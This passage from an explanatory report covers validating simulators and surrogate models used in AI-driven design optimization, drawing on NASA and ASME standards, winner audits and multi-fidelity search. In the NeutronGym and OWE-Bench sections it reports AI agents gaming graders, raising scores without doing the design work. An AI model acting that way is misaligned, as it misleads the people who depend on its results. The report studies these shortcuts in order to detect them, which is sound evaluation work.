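or about 0.0004 either side of 0.0250. The 1.25 is a safety factor. It rises to 3 for someone who has used only two grids, because two results can't reveal the order. The index would then be 4%, assuming an order of 2.

The check adds little computation if the engineer starts with the finest grid. Halving the cell width in three dimensions multiplies the number of cells by eight, so the two coarser grids together have 14% as many cells as the finest. Reducing the error further takes much more computation, because halving the cell width again would lower the index to about 0.4% but require eight times as many cells.

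In the NPARC Alliance's example of a supersonic engine inlet, the theoretical order of convergence is 2 but the observed order is 1.79, perhaps because of shock waves or uneven grid spacing. The grid convergence index is still only 0.10%.

The tutorial also recommends a test of whether the grids are fine enough for the method to work. The index for the two coarser grids, divided by 2^p times the index for the two finer grids, should be close to 1, and for the wing it is 0.96. This test is weak when p comes from the same three results, because the ratio then always equals the finest result divided by the middle one, here 0.0250/0.0260, and is close to 1 whenever those two results are close. Adding a fourth grid, or comparing the observed order with the theoretical one, would be a stronger test.

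The extrapolation isn't valid close to a shock wave, where the flow changes abruptly. *Model Validation and Uncertainty Quantification, Volume 3* also notes that rounding errors eventually grow as the cells shrink, and can exceed the error that refinement removes.

The index's main weakness for design searches is that it applies to only one shape. If an optimizer adds a ridge narrower than a grid cell, the 1.7% for the original wing doesn't measure the error for the new one. The well-proven program used to design the Sleipner platform failed in a similar way.

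### Comparing the simulation with an experiment

Once engineers know the numerical error, they can test whether the equations describe reality. For fluid flow and heat transfer, ASME publishes a standard method called VVUQ 20, formerly V&V 20. It defines the comparison error as

E = S − D

where S is the simulated value and D is the measured one. Three things besides wrong physics can make E differ from zero: numerical error in the simulation, uncertain inputs, and measurement error. If they are independent, their combined uncertainty is

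u = √(u_num² + u_input² + u_D²)

and the error due to the equations themselves probably lies between E − u and E + u.

Suppose a wind tunnel test measures the wing's drag coefficient as 0.0265, so E is 0.0250 − 0.0265, or −0.0015. The numerical uncertainty, from the grid convergence index, is 0.0004. Uncertainty about the wing's exact angle and the airspeed adds another 0.0004, and the measurement uncertainty is 0.0007. If all three figures use the same confidence level, they combine to 0.0009. The equations therefore understate the drag by 0.0006 to 0.0024, or roughly 2 to 9%.

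If the tunnel had given 0.0256 instead, E would be −0.0006, which is smaller in magnitude than the combined uncertainty. The engineer could not then tell whether the equations were wrong, as happened with the thrown ball.

A small E relative to the uncertainty is therefore weak evidence if the experiment was imprecise. If the wind-tunnel measurement were uncertain by 0.0030, even a simulator that understated drag by 10% would seem consistent with it. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) requires, at a minimum, that the uncertainty ranges of the simulation and the measurement overlap, which an imprecise measurement makes easier. In the accompanying handbook, NASA (2026) recommends statistical tests as more reliable than overlap. It also advises teams to decide what counts as good agreement before they see the results, so that a tight budget or deadline doesn't influence the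 decision.

Only some of this uncertainty matters when somebody uses the simulator for a new design. Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, distinguishes uncertainties that "travel" with a model from those that don't. For example, an error in the turbulence equations also affects predictions for the next wing, but an error in the balance that measured drag in one wind tunnel does not.

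### Which comparisons to make

A good match with measured data validates a simulator only at the point tested. ASME gives the example of planners who will use a traffic model to decide where to build roads. They should test it with data from rush hour, not from a quiet Sunday morning. A 2024 supplement, VVUQ 20.1, describes how to combine the errors at many points into an overall assessment, which can allow for uncertainties that the points share.

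The choice of which quantity to test matters as much as the choice of conditions. If a simulator overstates both lift and drag by 10%, their ratio is still exactly right, so testing only the ratio would not reveal either error. NASA points out that each output of a simulator may have its own validated domain.

A simulator used for design search must also rank designs correctly, and even an accurate one may not. NASA's standard allows a comparison to include how strongly results respond to changes in the inputs. This comparison would often be the most useful part of the validation for an optimizer.

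NASA uses a model of the International Space Station's solar arrays as an example of the highest level of validation. The model predicts the arrays' electric current, which depends on the shadows that other parts of the station cast on them. It simplifies the station's shape and most of the light reflected from nearby hardware, but its predictions matched video and electrical measurements from orbit. Engineers had the advantage of working with an existing station, so they could take measurements across its whole range of operation.

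### Why calibration data can't validate

A simulator tuned to an experiment will match that experiment even if its physics is wrong. Suppose the thrown ball fell short because of a headwind, and an engineer who doesn't know about the wind tunes the drag coefficient until the simulation gives the measured 80.26 metres. If the wind reverses and the real ball flies 93 metres, the tuned simulator is wrong by about 13 metres, while the untuned simulator's prediction of 86.61 metres is wrong by about 6.

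A simulator often has to be tuned to match real launches, because nobody can calculate every drag coefficient from first principles. It should then be tested on new launches in different conditions, since launches in the same wind would match the tuned simulator even if the tuning had masked an error.

Learned models make the problem worse because they contain many adjustable parameters. NASA warns that a surrogate can overfit, giving good results on the data used to tune it and poor results on other inputs. NASA recommends tuning with only part of the data and validating with the rest.

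Held-back data also lose value with repeated use. If a team tries fifty versions of a surrogate and keeps the one that best predicts the held-back designs, those designs have helped tune it. Kadian and colleagues faced a mild form of this problem when they chose settings for their robot simulator.

Measurements can also depend on the simulator in less obvious ways, as the MatterGen team's stiffness measurement depended on DFT.

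### How much evidence a decision needs

Validation estimates a simulator's error, but someone still has to decide whether the result is good enough. ASME's standard for medical devices, VVUQ 40 (formerly V&V 40), calls for evidence in proportion to how heavily a decision relies on the model and to the consequences if the decision is wrong (ASME, 2026).

ASME's worked example concerns the tibial tray, the part of an artificial knee that sits on top of the shin bone. The tray comes in several sizes, and the manufacturer uses a simulator to identify the one most likely to crack, then tests that size in the laboratory. If the simulator identifies the wrong size, the weakest tray could go untested. VVUQ 40 would require stronger evidence if the simulation replaced the laboratory test, because the decision would then rely more on the simulator.

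The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes the same approach in *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023), its guidance for manufacturers who submit simulated evidence. The guidance covers models based on physics or biological mechanisms. It excludes standalone machine-learning models, according to MedTech Intelligence's *FDA Publishes Final Guidance on Assessing Credibility of CM&S in Device Submissions*.

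NASA turns the two considerations into a grid. It developed its standard partly in response to the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, and the current version has 43 requirements. In the table below, "full" means that a simulation is a clear candidate for meeting all of them, "optional" means that managers and technical authorities decide, and "low" means that there is no critical reason to apply them:

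| Influence of the simulation | Negligible consequence | Minor | Moderate | Significant | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling | Low | Optional | Full | Full | Full |
| Significant | Low | Optional | Optional | Full | Full |
| Moderate | Low | Optional | Optional | Optional | Full |
| Minor | Low | Low | Low | Optional | Optional |
| Negligible | Low | Low | Low | Low | Optional |

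The influence is "controlling" if the simulation is the only information available. For a conventional wing, engineers have flight or test data from similar systems, so the simulation is one of several sources. If an AI designs a wing unlike any other, they may have only the simulation. An unusual design therefore needs more evidence, which is also harder to get. Building and testing the wing would reduce the simulation's influence.

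NASA also rates the validation itself from 0 to 4. Level 4 requires good agreement with the real system in its real environment, across its whole range of operation and for every output. Comparison with measurements of a similar system earns level 2 at most. Nobody can measure a design before its first prototype exists, so until then its simulator can score above level 2 only by comparison with a better simulator that has itself earned the higher level. NASA advises against combining this rating with those for other factors, such as verification or data quality, so thorough testing of the program can't make up for missing experiments.

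The standard is mandatory only where a NASA programme adopts it, and programmes can adapt its requirements with approval.

### Rules for learned models

NASA's 2026 handbook adds guidance on AI. A learned model that predicts how a physical system will respond has to meet the same credibility tests as any other model, with validation data that are independent of its training data. Engineers should also show that the training data cover both normal and abnormal conditions and aren't so clean that the model fails on noisy inputs, and that the model hasn't learned coincidental patterns.

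Some of NASA's guidance will be hard to apply. NASA asks for enough data to fit every parameter of a model with the confidence its use requires, but modern neural networks often have more parameters than training examples and still predict well. NASA also acknowledges that many "open" models are released without their training data, which may make them impossible to evaluate properly.

ASME's March 2026 catalogue lists eleven standards, guides and reports on verification and validation, none specifically about learned models. But its guideline on choosing simulation software, VVUQ 60.1, applies to software based on empirical data as well as software based on theory.

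### Virtual tests of automated vehicles

The EU's 2022 regulation on driverless vehicles (EUR-Lex) lets manufacturers use virtual tests as part of the safety evidence for getting a vehicle approved for the road, if they can show that the simulator is credible. Manufacturers have to give the authorities a "simulation handbook" that covers many of the same topics as NASA's standard, including numerical errors, calibration, validation and the competence of the staff. If the results are uncertain, they have to add a safety margin. The authorities can audit these documents and run their own physical tests.

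*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (March 2026) extended the rules for automated valet parking, for example by requiring a test in which a small object blocks the car's path just after a ramp. It did not change the credibility assessment.

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle rules adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving, as reported in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must show that their virtual testing tools are credible, combine simulation with track tests and trials on real roads, and monitor the vehicles in use, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). An amendment to one of the texts, proposed two weeks before the vote, would have required manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each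 set of simulation tools, according to the regulatory database GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

### Exceptions that a search can find

All these procedures compare a simulator with reality under conditions that somebody chose. Suppose a simulator badly overrates one wing in a thousand, and engineers validate it on 20 wings picked at random. There is a 98% chance that none of the 20 is overrated. The engineers would need to test about 3,000 wings to have a 95% chance of including even one. An optimizer that scores 100,000 wings will score about a hundred overrated ones, which could easily take all the top places. The simulator is accurate for nearly every wing, as the validation indicated, but the search chose one of the exceptions. Much the same happened with the well-tested energy model in William Punch's carbon search.

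The EU regulation comes closest to addressing the risk that an optimizer will exploit simulator errors. Manufacturers have to explore the simulator's inputs widely enough to find combinations that make it unstable or unrealistic, but this mainly catches errors that look wrong. A simulated car that brakes in 30 metres when a real one needs 33 looks normal, and an optimizer could still exploit the difference. The regulation also requires manufacturers to choose enough validation scenarios for the simulator to perform equally well outside them, which no finite set of tests can guarantee. A more direct check is to run the search and audit the designs it selects.

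Validating a simulator for a narrow stated use can keep optimizers from exploiting its errors, as long as people respect the limits. The knee-implant simulator compares a few sizes of one tray, so a search has almost nothing to exploit. Choosing among a million new tray shapes would be a different use, and the manufacturer would have to assess the evidence again. Limiting the use helps less in AI design, where the stated use may be to search a very large range of shapes that nobody has seen before.

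Engineers can also reply that a physical test comes last. If the optimizer picks a wing that the simulator overrated, a wind tunnel test will reveal its drag before anyone flies it. The company loses the money it spent on a prototype and perhaps misses a better wing that the simulator ranked lower, but nobody gets hurt. This reply is convincing whenever the test measures the property that the simulator got wrong.

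Validation against physical tests is weaker for rare failures. Suppose a driving system fails in one of every 10,000 dangerous situations. A hundred track tests would have about a 1% chance of revealing the problem, while a million simulated situations should contain about a hundred failures. Manufacturers therefore rely on simulators most for rare failures, where physical tests can do little to check the results. If a manufacturer also trains the driving system in the simulator that later helps to approve it, the training may favour behaviour that is safe only in simulation. Monitoring on real roads can reveal such a fault, but only after the vehicle has met the situation in traffic.

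## How can a simulator be tested against the search that will use it?

What matters in a search is the simulator's error on the winner, which ordinary validation may never test. Suppose a simulator badly overrates a fraction p of all designs, and a search picks the highest score from a pool of N. In the worst case, every overrated design outscores every accurately scored one, so a single overrated design in the pool is enough to produce a bad winner. The probability of this is

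1 − (1 − p)^N

which is close to Np as long as Np is small. With p at 0.1%, it is 1% for a pool of 10 designs and 9.5% for a pool of 100. For a pool of 1,000, it is 63%.

A random sample would have to be very large to show that the search is unlikely to pick an overrated design. The worst-case chance of picking one from a pool of 1,000 stays below 1% only if the simulator overrates at most about one design in 100,000. To be 95% confident of that, engineers would have to check roughly 300,000 random designs and find none overrated.

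A random sample also can't show whether a search would select the overrated designs. For example, Ma and Zhao, who proved the ceiling on a winner's over-prediction, trained two linear models with the same procedure to predict how well different settings of a machine-learning program would perform. One model substantially overrated 24.7% of random candidates and the other 25.2%. When each model was used to pick winners from pools of 1,000 candidates, the first model's winners were never overrated and the second's always were.

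### Auditing the winners

Ma and Zhao propose testing a surrogate in the same way that the search will use it:

1. Draw a pool of designs, of the same size and from the same source as in the real search.
2. Let the surrogate score the pool and choose a winner.
3. Check only the winner with the reference evaluation.
4. Repeat with fresh pools and count how often the winner was overrated.

If 300 winners in a row pass, an engineer can be 95% confident that at most about 1% of future winners will be overrated, whatever the pool size. For the wings in *WingBench*, checking 300 winners with CFD would take about 9,000 processor-core hours, while checking 300,000 random wings would take about 9 million.

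The audit can also set a floor under the winner's true performance. In one test, Ma and Zhao audited 120 winners, each from a pool of 100 neural-network architectures, and used the 12th-lowest true value as the floor. Their proof gives 95% confidence that at most 20% of later winners will fall below such a floor. In practice, between 3% and 10% fell below it.

For comparison, a floor based on 120 random candidates subtracts a safety margin from each prediction. It worked roughly as intended for other random candidates, but for one surrogate, 99% of the winners fell below it. At most 15% of winners fell below the audited floor in the same comparison.

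A floor doesn't show that the surrogate chose well, because the pool may have contained a much better design. To test this, Ma and Zhao draw one extra design in each round, check it too, and count how often it beats the winner by more than a set tolerance. Across their 432 surrogates, this rate correlated with regret at 0.89 to 0.99 (rank correlation), depending on the task and training data. With a more practical 120 rounds, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.94, still higher than those for R-squared in every case. They acknowledge that the audit tracks regret closely partly because it measures nearly the same thing. However, engineers can run the audit without knowing the best design in any pool.

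Turning this rate into a guarantee takes many more evaluations. For pools of 100, it takes about 3,000 rounds, or 6,000 reference evaluations, to show that the surrogate misses a clearly better design at most 10% of the time. Ma and Zhao prove that, in the worst case, no other audit can give this guarantee with substantially fewer evaluations.

Even a perfect surrogate can fail this stricter test. An extra design will beat the best of 99 others about 1% of the time simply because it is better. The guarantee multiplies that rate by the pool size of 100, so it can't rule out failure unless most of those wins are smaller than the tolerance.

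### Proposing and certifying

Ma and Zhao also set a rule for the search itself. A team can use any information to decide which design to try next, including a surrogate trained on its own predictions, but only reference evaluations can determine which design the team declares best, when it stops and what performance it reports. Under this rule, a bad surrogate can waste evaluations but can't make a false conclusion more likely.

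In their example of what happens without the rule, design A is worth 0 and design B is worth 1, but the surrogate predicts the reverse. A program records each prediction as if it were a measurement, then runs the surrogate again. Since the surrogate's predictions never change, the averages stay at 1 for A and 0 for B. If the program takes the uncertainty after k entries to be ±2/√k, the two ranges no longer overlap after 17 entries. The program then ranks A above B with high confidence, although nobody has tested either design.

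The same failure can affect robot controllers if a program counts runs in a learned world model as real trials. The controller that made fireballs disappear in Ha and Schmidhuber's model would have had thousands of successful "trials" by that count.

The rule worked well in a search over 1,152 settings of a machine-learning program. The search reached its target quality after 94 reference evaluations with proposals from a good surrogate, compared with 204 with random proposals. A surrogate trained on poor candidates did worse than random proposals for most of the 340-evaluation budget, but the reported results still came from reference evaluations.

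Following the rule doesn't prove that the winner is the best design available. When Ma and Zhao required statistical proof that the chosen setting was close to the best, the search took about 480,000 noisy evaluations. Most engineers would have to settle for a good design with a measured value.

Predictions can still contribute to a conclusion if measurements correct them. *Reliable Algorithm Selection for Machine Learning-Guided Design* (Fannjiang and Park, 2025) chooses between design algorithms using prediction-powered inference, which averages a model's predictions over many designs, then adjusts the average using the errors measured on real data. The method is guaranteed to work with high probability if researchers know how often the search proposes each design relative to the original sampling. Fannjiang and Park also tested it with estimates of these relative frequencies, on simulated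 protein and RNA tasks. But Fannjiang and Listgarten warn that such estimates become less stable as the new designs move away from the measured ones, which is when they are most needed.

### Why approval lapses

An audit covers one trained surrogate, one source of designs and one measure of performance. A retrained surrogate needs a new audit, because it can behave very differently from the old one even with the same training recipe and average accuracy, as the two linear models did. Its own predictions can't replace that audit, for the same reason they couldn't settle the choice between A and B.

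Even a small change in the source of designs can make the guarantee worthless. If 3% of the designs come from a new source, a pool of 100 will contain about three of them, and in the worst case one of these always wins. When Ma and Zhao mixed weak architectures into their pools, the guarantee weakened much more slowly than in this worst case. The floors first broke their 20% limit when about a fifth of the distribution had shifted, and a new audit of 120 winners restored them in all 48 cases. When the two changed the task to recognising a different set of images, all 24 new audits gave floors that held.

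This limitation is more serious for an evolutionary algorithm or a language-model agent, which changes its source of designs every round. Ma and Zhao assume that the designs in each pool are independent draws from a fixed source. Engineers could instead treat a complete search as one round, repeat it from different random starts, and check each final winner. The floor should still apply, because its proof requires only independent winners from the same process. But they would have to run 120 complete searches, and repeat them whenever they changed the surrogate or the search method.

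### When an audit pays for itself

Ma and Zhao measured how much a surrogate reduces the number of reference evaluations needed to find an architecture in the top 1%. Picking at random takes about 100 evaluations. The surrogate's top-ranked architecture from a pool of 100 was in the top 1% about a quarter of the time, so finding one took about 4 evaluations, a 25-fold reduction.

That figure leaves out 200 evaluations for training the surrogate and 120 for the audit. With these included, the reduction is 14-fold for a team that wants 100 good designs and 6-fold for one that wants 25. A team that wants only one would need about 324 evaluations instead of 100, so it would do better without the surrogate. The baseline is also random picks, and a better search that used only reference evaluations would narrow the gap.

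The choice of training data also affects how many training evaluations a surrogate needs before it is approved. On an artificial test problem, surrogates trained on the designs they already rated highest needed three times as many as surrogates trained on random designs. The concentrated data left other regions unexplored, and the surrogate could still be wrong there. Training on the designs with the most uncertain predictions worked about as well as random sampling. *Data-efficient Bayesian-guided design selection from large candidate sets* (2026) selects uncertain designs in this way to train a surrogate for metamaterials, whose properties depend on their internal structure.

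### How far the benchmarks represent physical design

Ma and Zhao could calculate the exact regret of every choice because their machine-learning tasks came with a recorded result for every candidate. This also made auditing easier than it would be for a wing or a molecule. In *WingBench*, CFD returned no score for 60% of the requests, and an audit that ignored such failures would cover only wings that CFD could handle. Ma and Zhao's candidates also came from fixed lists, so a search couldn't keep changing a design until the surrogate's assumptions failed, as it could by thinning a strut.

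Auditing 120 winners is realistic in some fields but not in others. The docking researchers tested about 500 molecules for a single protein, so they could afford such an audit, but nobody would build 120 full-size wings. Engineers could audit a wing surrogate against CFD instead, but they would miss any error the surrogate had learned from CFD.

Large sets of laboratory measurements would make a fairer test. In *Machine Learning-Assisted Directed Protein Evolution with Combinatorial Libraries*, Wu, Kan and colleagues (2019) used published measurements of many variants of the protein GB1 to show that machine learning could find better variants than other methods of directed evolution. Researchers could run the winner audit on the same data, so that the test would include real measurement noise. The designs would still be variants of one natural protein, so the test would be less informative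 about entirely new proteins.

I think the mathematical argument for auditing winners carries over to physical design better than the numbers do. Random samples miss rare errors in any field, but the 25-fold saving depends on how good the surrogate was on one benchmark.

### Testing the scoring task

Flawed scoring rules can reward the wrong thing even when the simulator is accurate. Ding and Do looked for such flaws in NeutronGym, their set of design tasks for neutron instruments. In a typical task, an AI agent sets the widths and mirror coating of a guide that carries neutrons to a sample. The simulator McStas then traces 100,000 simulated neutron rays through the design in about 33 milliseconds.

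The grader makes four checks in order. The settings must be valid, a short simulation must finish, and the full simulation must record at least 500 neutron events at the detector. The design earns 0.25 for each of these. The last check compares its performance with a target, and a design that reaches this stage scores

0.75 + 0.25 × min(r, 2)

where r is above 1 if the design beats the target. No language model judges the result.

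Two of the nine faults that Ding and Do found made the grader reject correct designs, rather than let an agent score without designing anything. In one case, the grader treated an extra diagnostic detector as the main one. Another fault was the optimizer's curse. The best of 30 noisy simulations had set the target, and when Ding and Do repeated that simulation with new random numbers, the result fell short.

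The most dramatic fault was in a task that rewarded designs for neutrons scattered by a sample. Opening the pinholes as wide as possible let the direct beam leak around the beamstop, the block meant to keep it off the detector. One such design scored almost 12,000 times the target. Of the 35 best designs that Ding and Do had saved, 22 scored well because of this leak. The leaked neutrons would hit a real detector too, so the fault was in the objective rather than the ray tracing.

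They now test each task with simple probes that use no AI model. One probe looks for a single fixed design that passes many versions of the task. Another applies rules that read numbers from the prompt, and a third tries the solution to each version on all the others. They reject a task if a rule that just copies numbers from the prompt works, if the starting design already passes, or if a fixed design might pass more than 20% of versions, allowing for sampling error. A rule that solves the optics equations doesn't disqualify a task, because it uses the physics the task is meant to test.

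They rejected four task designs, although they kept the scattering task for evaluation:

| Task | Problem |
|---|---|
| Neutron guide, first version | Targets were so easy that untrained models passed 80–93% of the time |
| Neutron guide, repaired | Copying two limits from the prompt passed 96.3% |
| Scattering instrument | A rule that read the prompt passed 56% |
| Curved guide, first version | In about a quarter of cases, almost any design that let the beam through would pass |

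On the repaired guide task, reinforcement learning raised a small model's success rate from 18.0% to 98.7%, but the copying rule did about as well. Ding and Do replaced the task with one in which the model must match the beam width and spread of a hidden design to within 5%. The best fixed design passes only 4.0% of the time. Training raised the same model's success rate from 11.3% to 76.7%, which is much better evidence that it learned something about design.

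The probes also depend on a good search. When Ding and Do tried five values of each setting in the scattering task, the best fixed design passed 12% of the time, but a design between those values passed 51% of the time.

Reviewing the agents' work afterwards can catch shortcuts that nobody thought to probe for. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a set of long engineering tasks, used language models to read all 2,912 attempts and people to check what the models flagged. This review found 38 cases of agents trying to raise the score without doing the work, eight of which had earned points. In one computer-aided design task, the baseline is the score for copying a public model, so agents that returned stored public models gained little.

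### A ceiling from physics

NeutronGym's limit on beam intensity can expose some false scores without a reference design. Mirrors can focus a neutron beam onto a smaller spot, but the neutrons then arrive from a wider range of angles. As *Brightify* (2025) explains, Liouville's theorem says that a beam's density in position and direction together can't increase as it passes through such optics. The intensity at a detector is therefore at most

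brightness × area × solid angle × wavelength range

Suppose a source emits 100 million neutrons per second for each square centimetre, steradian (the unit of solid angle) and ångström of wavelength. A sample measures 2 by 2 centimetres and accepts neutrons within half a degree of straight ahead, horizontally and vertically, over a range of 1 ångström. The solid angle is about 0.0003 steradians. At most about 122,000 neutrons per second can therefore reach the sample within those limits, so a simulated result of 200,000 must be wrong.

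Ding and Do allow a 10% margin for random variation and small approximations. In 56 tests with extreme settings, the highest legitimate result was 1.6% above the limit. A valid design had once exceeded the limit by 14% because its detector recorded only 250 events, which is one reason the grader requires 500.

Only two tasks use the ceiling. In the scattering task, it is too loose to catch most errors because the sample scatters neutrons in all directions, so the detector receives far fewer than the ceiling allows.

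### Errors the probes can't detect

The fixed-design probe can miss a shortcut that many designs share. The first curved-guide task passed the probe because no single design solved more than 10.7% of versions. Ding and Do found the problem only when they looked at which designs solved the task, and they have no general test for this kind of shortcut.

The probes also can't reveal errors in the simulator's physics, because McStas scores the probes as well as the agents. NeutronGym assumes perfect detectors, no background radiation and no gravity. Agreement with another program doesn't rule out such errors either. *A simulational study of the indirect geometry neutron spectrometer, BIFROST* (2020) found only minor differences between McStas and Geant4, but both would be wrong about a real instrument with a misaligned mirror if their inputs left out the misalignment.

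Such errors can be large. *Optimization of Ray-tracing Simulations to Confirm Performance of the GP-SANS Instrument* (Rogers, Frost and DeBeer-Schmitt, 2024) compared McStas with a real neutron beam at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in 12 configurations. McStas predicted about five times as many neutrons as the detector counted. Checking the result against the physical ceiling wouldn't have caught this error, because a beam with perfect mirrors could reach the predicted intensity.

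The simulated and measured rates still put all 12 configurations in the same order, which is encouraging for a search. However, the highest rate was more than 200 times the lowest, so the ranking was easy. McStas was less reliable at predicting smaller differences. It predicted that adding the eighth and last guide section would raise the count by 51 to 54%, but the measured gain was 21 to 33%. An optimizer weighing that gain against the section's price could make the wrong choice.

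Rogers and colleagues suspected worn mirror coatings or misaligned guides. They adjusted 75 parameters to fit 48 measured rates, which brought the simulation within 5% of the measurements partway along the beam but left errors of up to 65% at the sample. Because they had more parameters than measurements, they couldn't have told which parts were at fault even from a close fit. They recommended measuring the beam's spread and taking more readings at the sample.

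## Which search methods limit the harm from simulation error?

An audit measures how badly a simulator judges the winners of a search. Engineers can also change the search itself so that simulation error does less damage, which is quicker than patching each flaw after an optimizer has exploited it. The methods differ in what they assume about the error and in what they cost:

| Method | Assumption about the error | Main cost |
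|---|---|---|
| Trust region | It is small near a design that the reference has scored | A reference evaluation for every step |
| Discrepancy model | It changes smoothly from one design to another | Enough reference evaluations to learn the pattern |
| Uncertainty penalty | It is larger where surrogates disagree | Several surrogates to train, and some good designs rejected |
| Conservative training | The optimizer's own route leads to the overrated designs | Slower training, and some good designs rejected |
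| Robust optimization | It changes with the inputs, mesh or solver settings | Several simulations per design |
| Independent re-simulation | Another program doesn't share it | A second simulator |
| Conservation-law bound | It is large enough to break a physical limit | Working out the limit |

### Trust regions

A trust region is the set of designs close enough to the current one for a search to rely on a cheap simulator. Alexandrov, Dennis and colleagues, in *A Trust Region Framework for Managing the Use of Approximation Models*, adapted this idea from mathematical optimization to engineering design. Each round has four steps:

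1. Correct the cheap simulator so that its score, and the rate at which the score changes with each dimension, match the reference at the current design.
2. Find the best design in the trust region according to the corrected simulator.
3. Score that design with the reference, and divide the actual improvement by the predicted one.
4. Move to the new design if the reference score improved at all. Typically, shrink the trust region if the ratio is below 0.10 and enlarge it if the ratio is above 0.75.

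Suppose a wing has a drag coefficient of 0.0250, and the search may move its flap by up to 2 millimetres. The fast simulator predicts that the best move will reduce drag to 0.0230, and the reference gives 0.0234. The ratio of actual to predicted reduction is 0.0016/0.0020, or 0.8, so the search accepts the new wing and doubles the limit to 4 millimetres. In the next round, the fast simulator predicts a drag of 0.0204, but the reference gives 0.0240, which is worse than the current 0.0234. The ratio is −0.0006/0.0030, or −0.2, so the search keeps the current wing and halves the limit to 2 millimetres.

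An overrated design therefore wastes a reference evaluation but can't become the new starting point. Alexandrov and colleagues also outline a proof that the search converges from any starting design if the scores are smooth and the faster simulator's curvature stays within limits. Convergence here means that the rate at which the reference score changes with the design gets arbitrarily close to zero. The search therefore approaches a design that small changes would barely improve, though a very different wing could still be much better.

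The guarantee applies to the reference model, which may not match the real wing. *Survey of multifidelity methods in uncertainty propagation, inference, and optimization* (2018) acknowledges that almost all multifidelity methods treat their best model as the truth. The survey also describes a version of the method for reference models that don't provide derivatives.

*First-Order Model Management with Variable-Fidelity Physics Applied to Multi-Element Airfoil Optimization* (Alexandrov, Nielsen and colleagues, 2000) reports a NASA test of the method on a wing section with a flap. The reference simulation included the air's viscosity and took about 21 minutes per analysis. The faster simulation ignored viscosity and took 23 seconds. The test was severe because the changes that reduced drag in one simulation increased it in the other.

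The search corrected the faster simulation by multiplying its drag by a factor. At the current design, this factor equals the reference simulation's drag divided by the faster simulation's drag, and it changes linearly away from that design. The correction reversed the faster simulation's misleading trend. The search cut the drag coefficient from 0.0171 to 0.0148 with three reference analyses in about 2.4 hours, while a conventional search using only the reference simulation needed 14 analyses and 12 hours.

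The checks caught an error caused by missing physics, but they would have missed a bug common to both versions, since both ran in the same program. The search also had only two variables, the wing's angle and the flap's height, so the fivefold saving may not apply to larger problems. In general, the saving depends on how informative the low-fidelity simulator is. *BISTRO* (2025) notes that a more informative one lets the trust region grow, so the search needs fewer reference evaluations.

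### Multi-fidelity search and discrepancy models

Trust regions are one form of multi-fidelity search, which combines cheap and costly evaluations. Other forms model the difference between the two over the whole range of designs. *A graphical multi-fidelity Gaussian process model* (2021) describes a popular version from 2000 by the statisticians Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan:

reference score = ρ × cheap score + δ(design)

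Here ρ is a scale factor and δ is the discrepancy, a correction that can vary between designs. Suppose the fast simulator predicts that three brackets will carry 100, 120 and 140 kilonewtons, and the reference gives 85, 101 and 117. A ρ of 0.8 and a δ of 5 fit all three, so the model predicts 133 for a new bracket that the fast simulator scores at 160. If that bracket has very thin struts and the reference gives only 60, updating the model sets δ to about −68 for such brackets, which lowers its predictions for them.

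The model usually represents δ as a Gaussian process, a statistical curve whose uncertainty grows with distance from the designs the reference has scored. A search can use this uncertainty to decide which design to check next. A common rule is to pick the design with the highest expected improvement, which is the average amount by which it would beat the current best, counting a worse result as zero.

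For example, suppose the lowest drag found so far is 0.0250. The model predicts 0.0245 for wing A, with a standard deviation of 0.0001, and 0.0252 for wing B, with a standard deviation of 0.0020. Wing A's expected improvement is 0.0005. Wing B is probably worse than the current best, but its expected improvement is 0.0007 because it might be much better. The search therefore checks wing B first.

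Kennedy and O'Hagan, in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, extended the discrepancy to the gap between a simulator and reality:

measurement = simulator(design, parameters) + δ(design) + measurement error

*Inverting an Imperfect Model* (O'Hagan, 2015) uses a simple machine to show what happens without δ. Without friction, the machine would turn an effort of x into 0.65x of work, but friction reduces this to 0.65x/(1 + 0.05x). Fitting the frictionless formula to 11 measurements, taken at efforts between 0.1 and 4, gives an estimated rate of 0.562 with an uncertainty of 0.029. With unlimited measurements, the uncertainty falls to zero, but the estimate settles at 0.565 instead of the true rate of 0.65.

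With the discrepancy term δ in the model, predictions at an effort of 1.5 are accurate and improve with more data. At an effort of 6, more data from efforts below 4 doesn't help, and far outside the data the prediction reverts to that of the uncorrected simulator. With a rate of 0.565, the simulator predicts 3.4 units of work at an effort of 6, but the machine delivers 3.0. A discrepancy model can therefore detect an error that grows steadily across the tested range but miss the same error beyond it. It can also miss a narrow error between two tested designs.

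O'Hagan recommends building in what people know about the missing physics, for example that friction losses start at zero and grow with effort. *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation* (2025) suggests calibrating on several outputs or operating conditions, which helps distinguish a wrong parameter from a wrong equation.

Mikkola, Martinelli and colleagues (2022) point out in *Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization with Unreliable Information Sources* that an unreliable low-fidelity simulator can make this kind of search less efficient than using the reference alone. Their modified method guarantees, with a probability the user can set, that it will perform within a bound of a reference-only search. *MF-SCBO* (2026) combines a multi-fidelity model with a trust region. It can centre the region on a design based only on the model's prediction that the design is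 good, but it runs the reference first if that prediction looks unreliable.

### Penalties for uncertainty

Expected improvement can send a search towards uncertain designs because the reference will check them. If nobody can run the reference during the search, a penalty can steer it away from them instead. A common penalized score is

average prediction − k × spread of the predictions

where the predictions come from an ensemble of surrogates and k sets the degree of caution. *Learning-Augmented Optimization for Strategic Two-Echelon Spare Parts Network Design* (2026) instead ranks each design by one of its lower predictions. Suppose five surrogates give one design 20, 21, 21, 22 and 36, and another 22, 23, 23, 23 and 24. The first has the higher average, 24 against 23, but only because of a single optimistic surrogate. Ranking by the second-lowest prediction puts the other design first,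 by 23 to 21.

This catches errors that only some surrogates make. It misses errors they all make, and surrogates often share errors because they learn from the same data with similar networks. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out the consequences for language models that judge text, and the algebra applies to any ensemble. If J surrogates each have an error variance of σ² and their errors have an average correlation of r, the variance of the error in their average prediction is

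σ² × (1/J + r(J − 1)/J)

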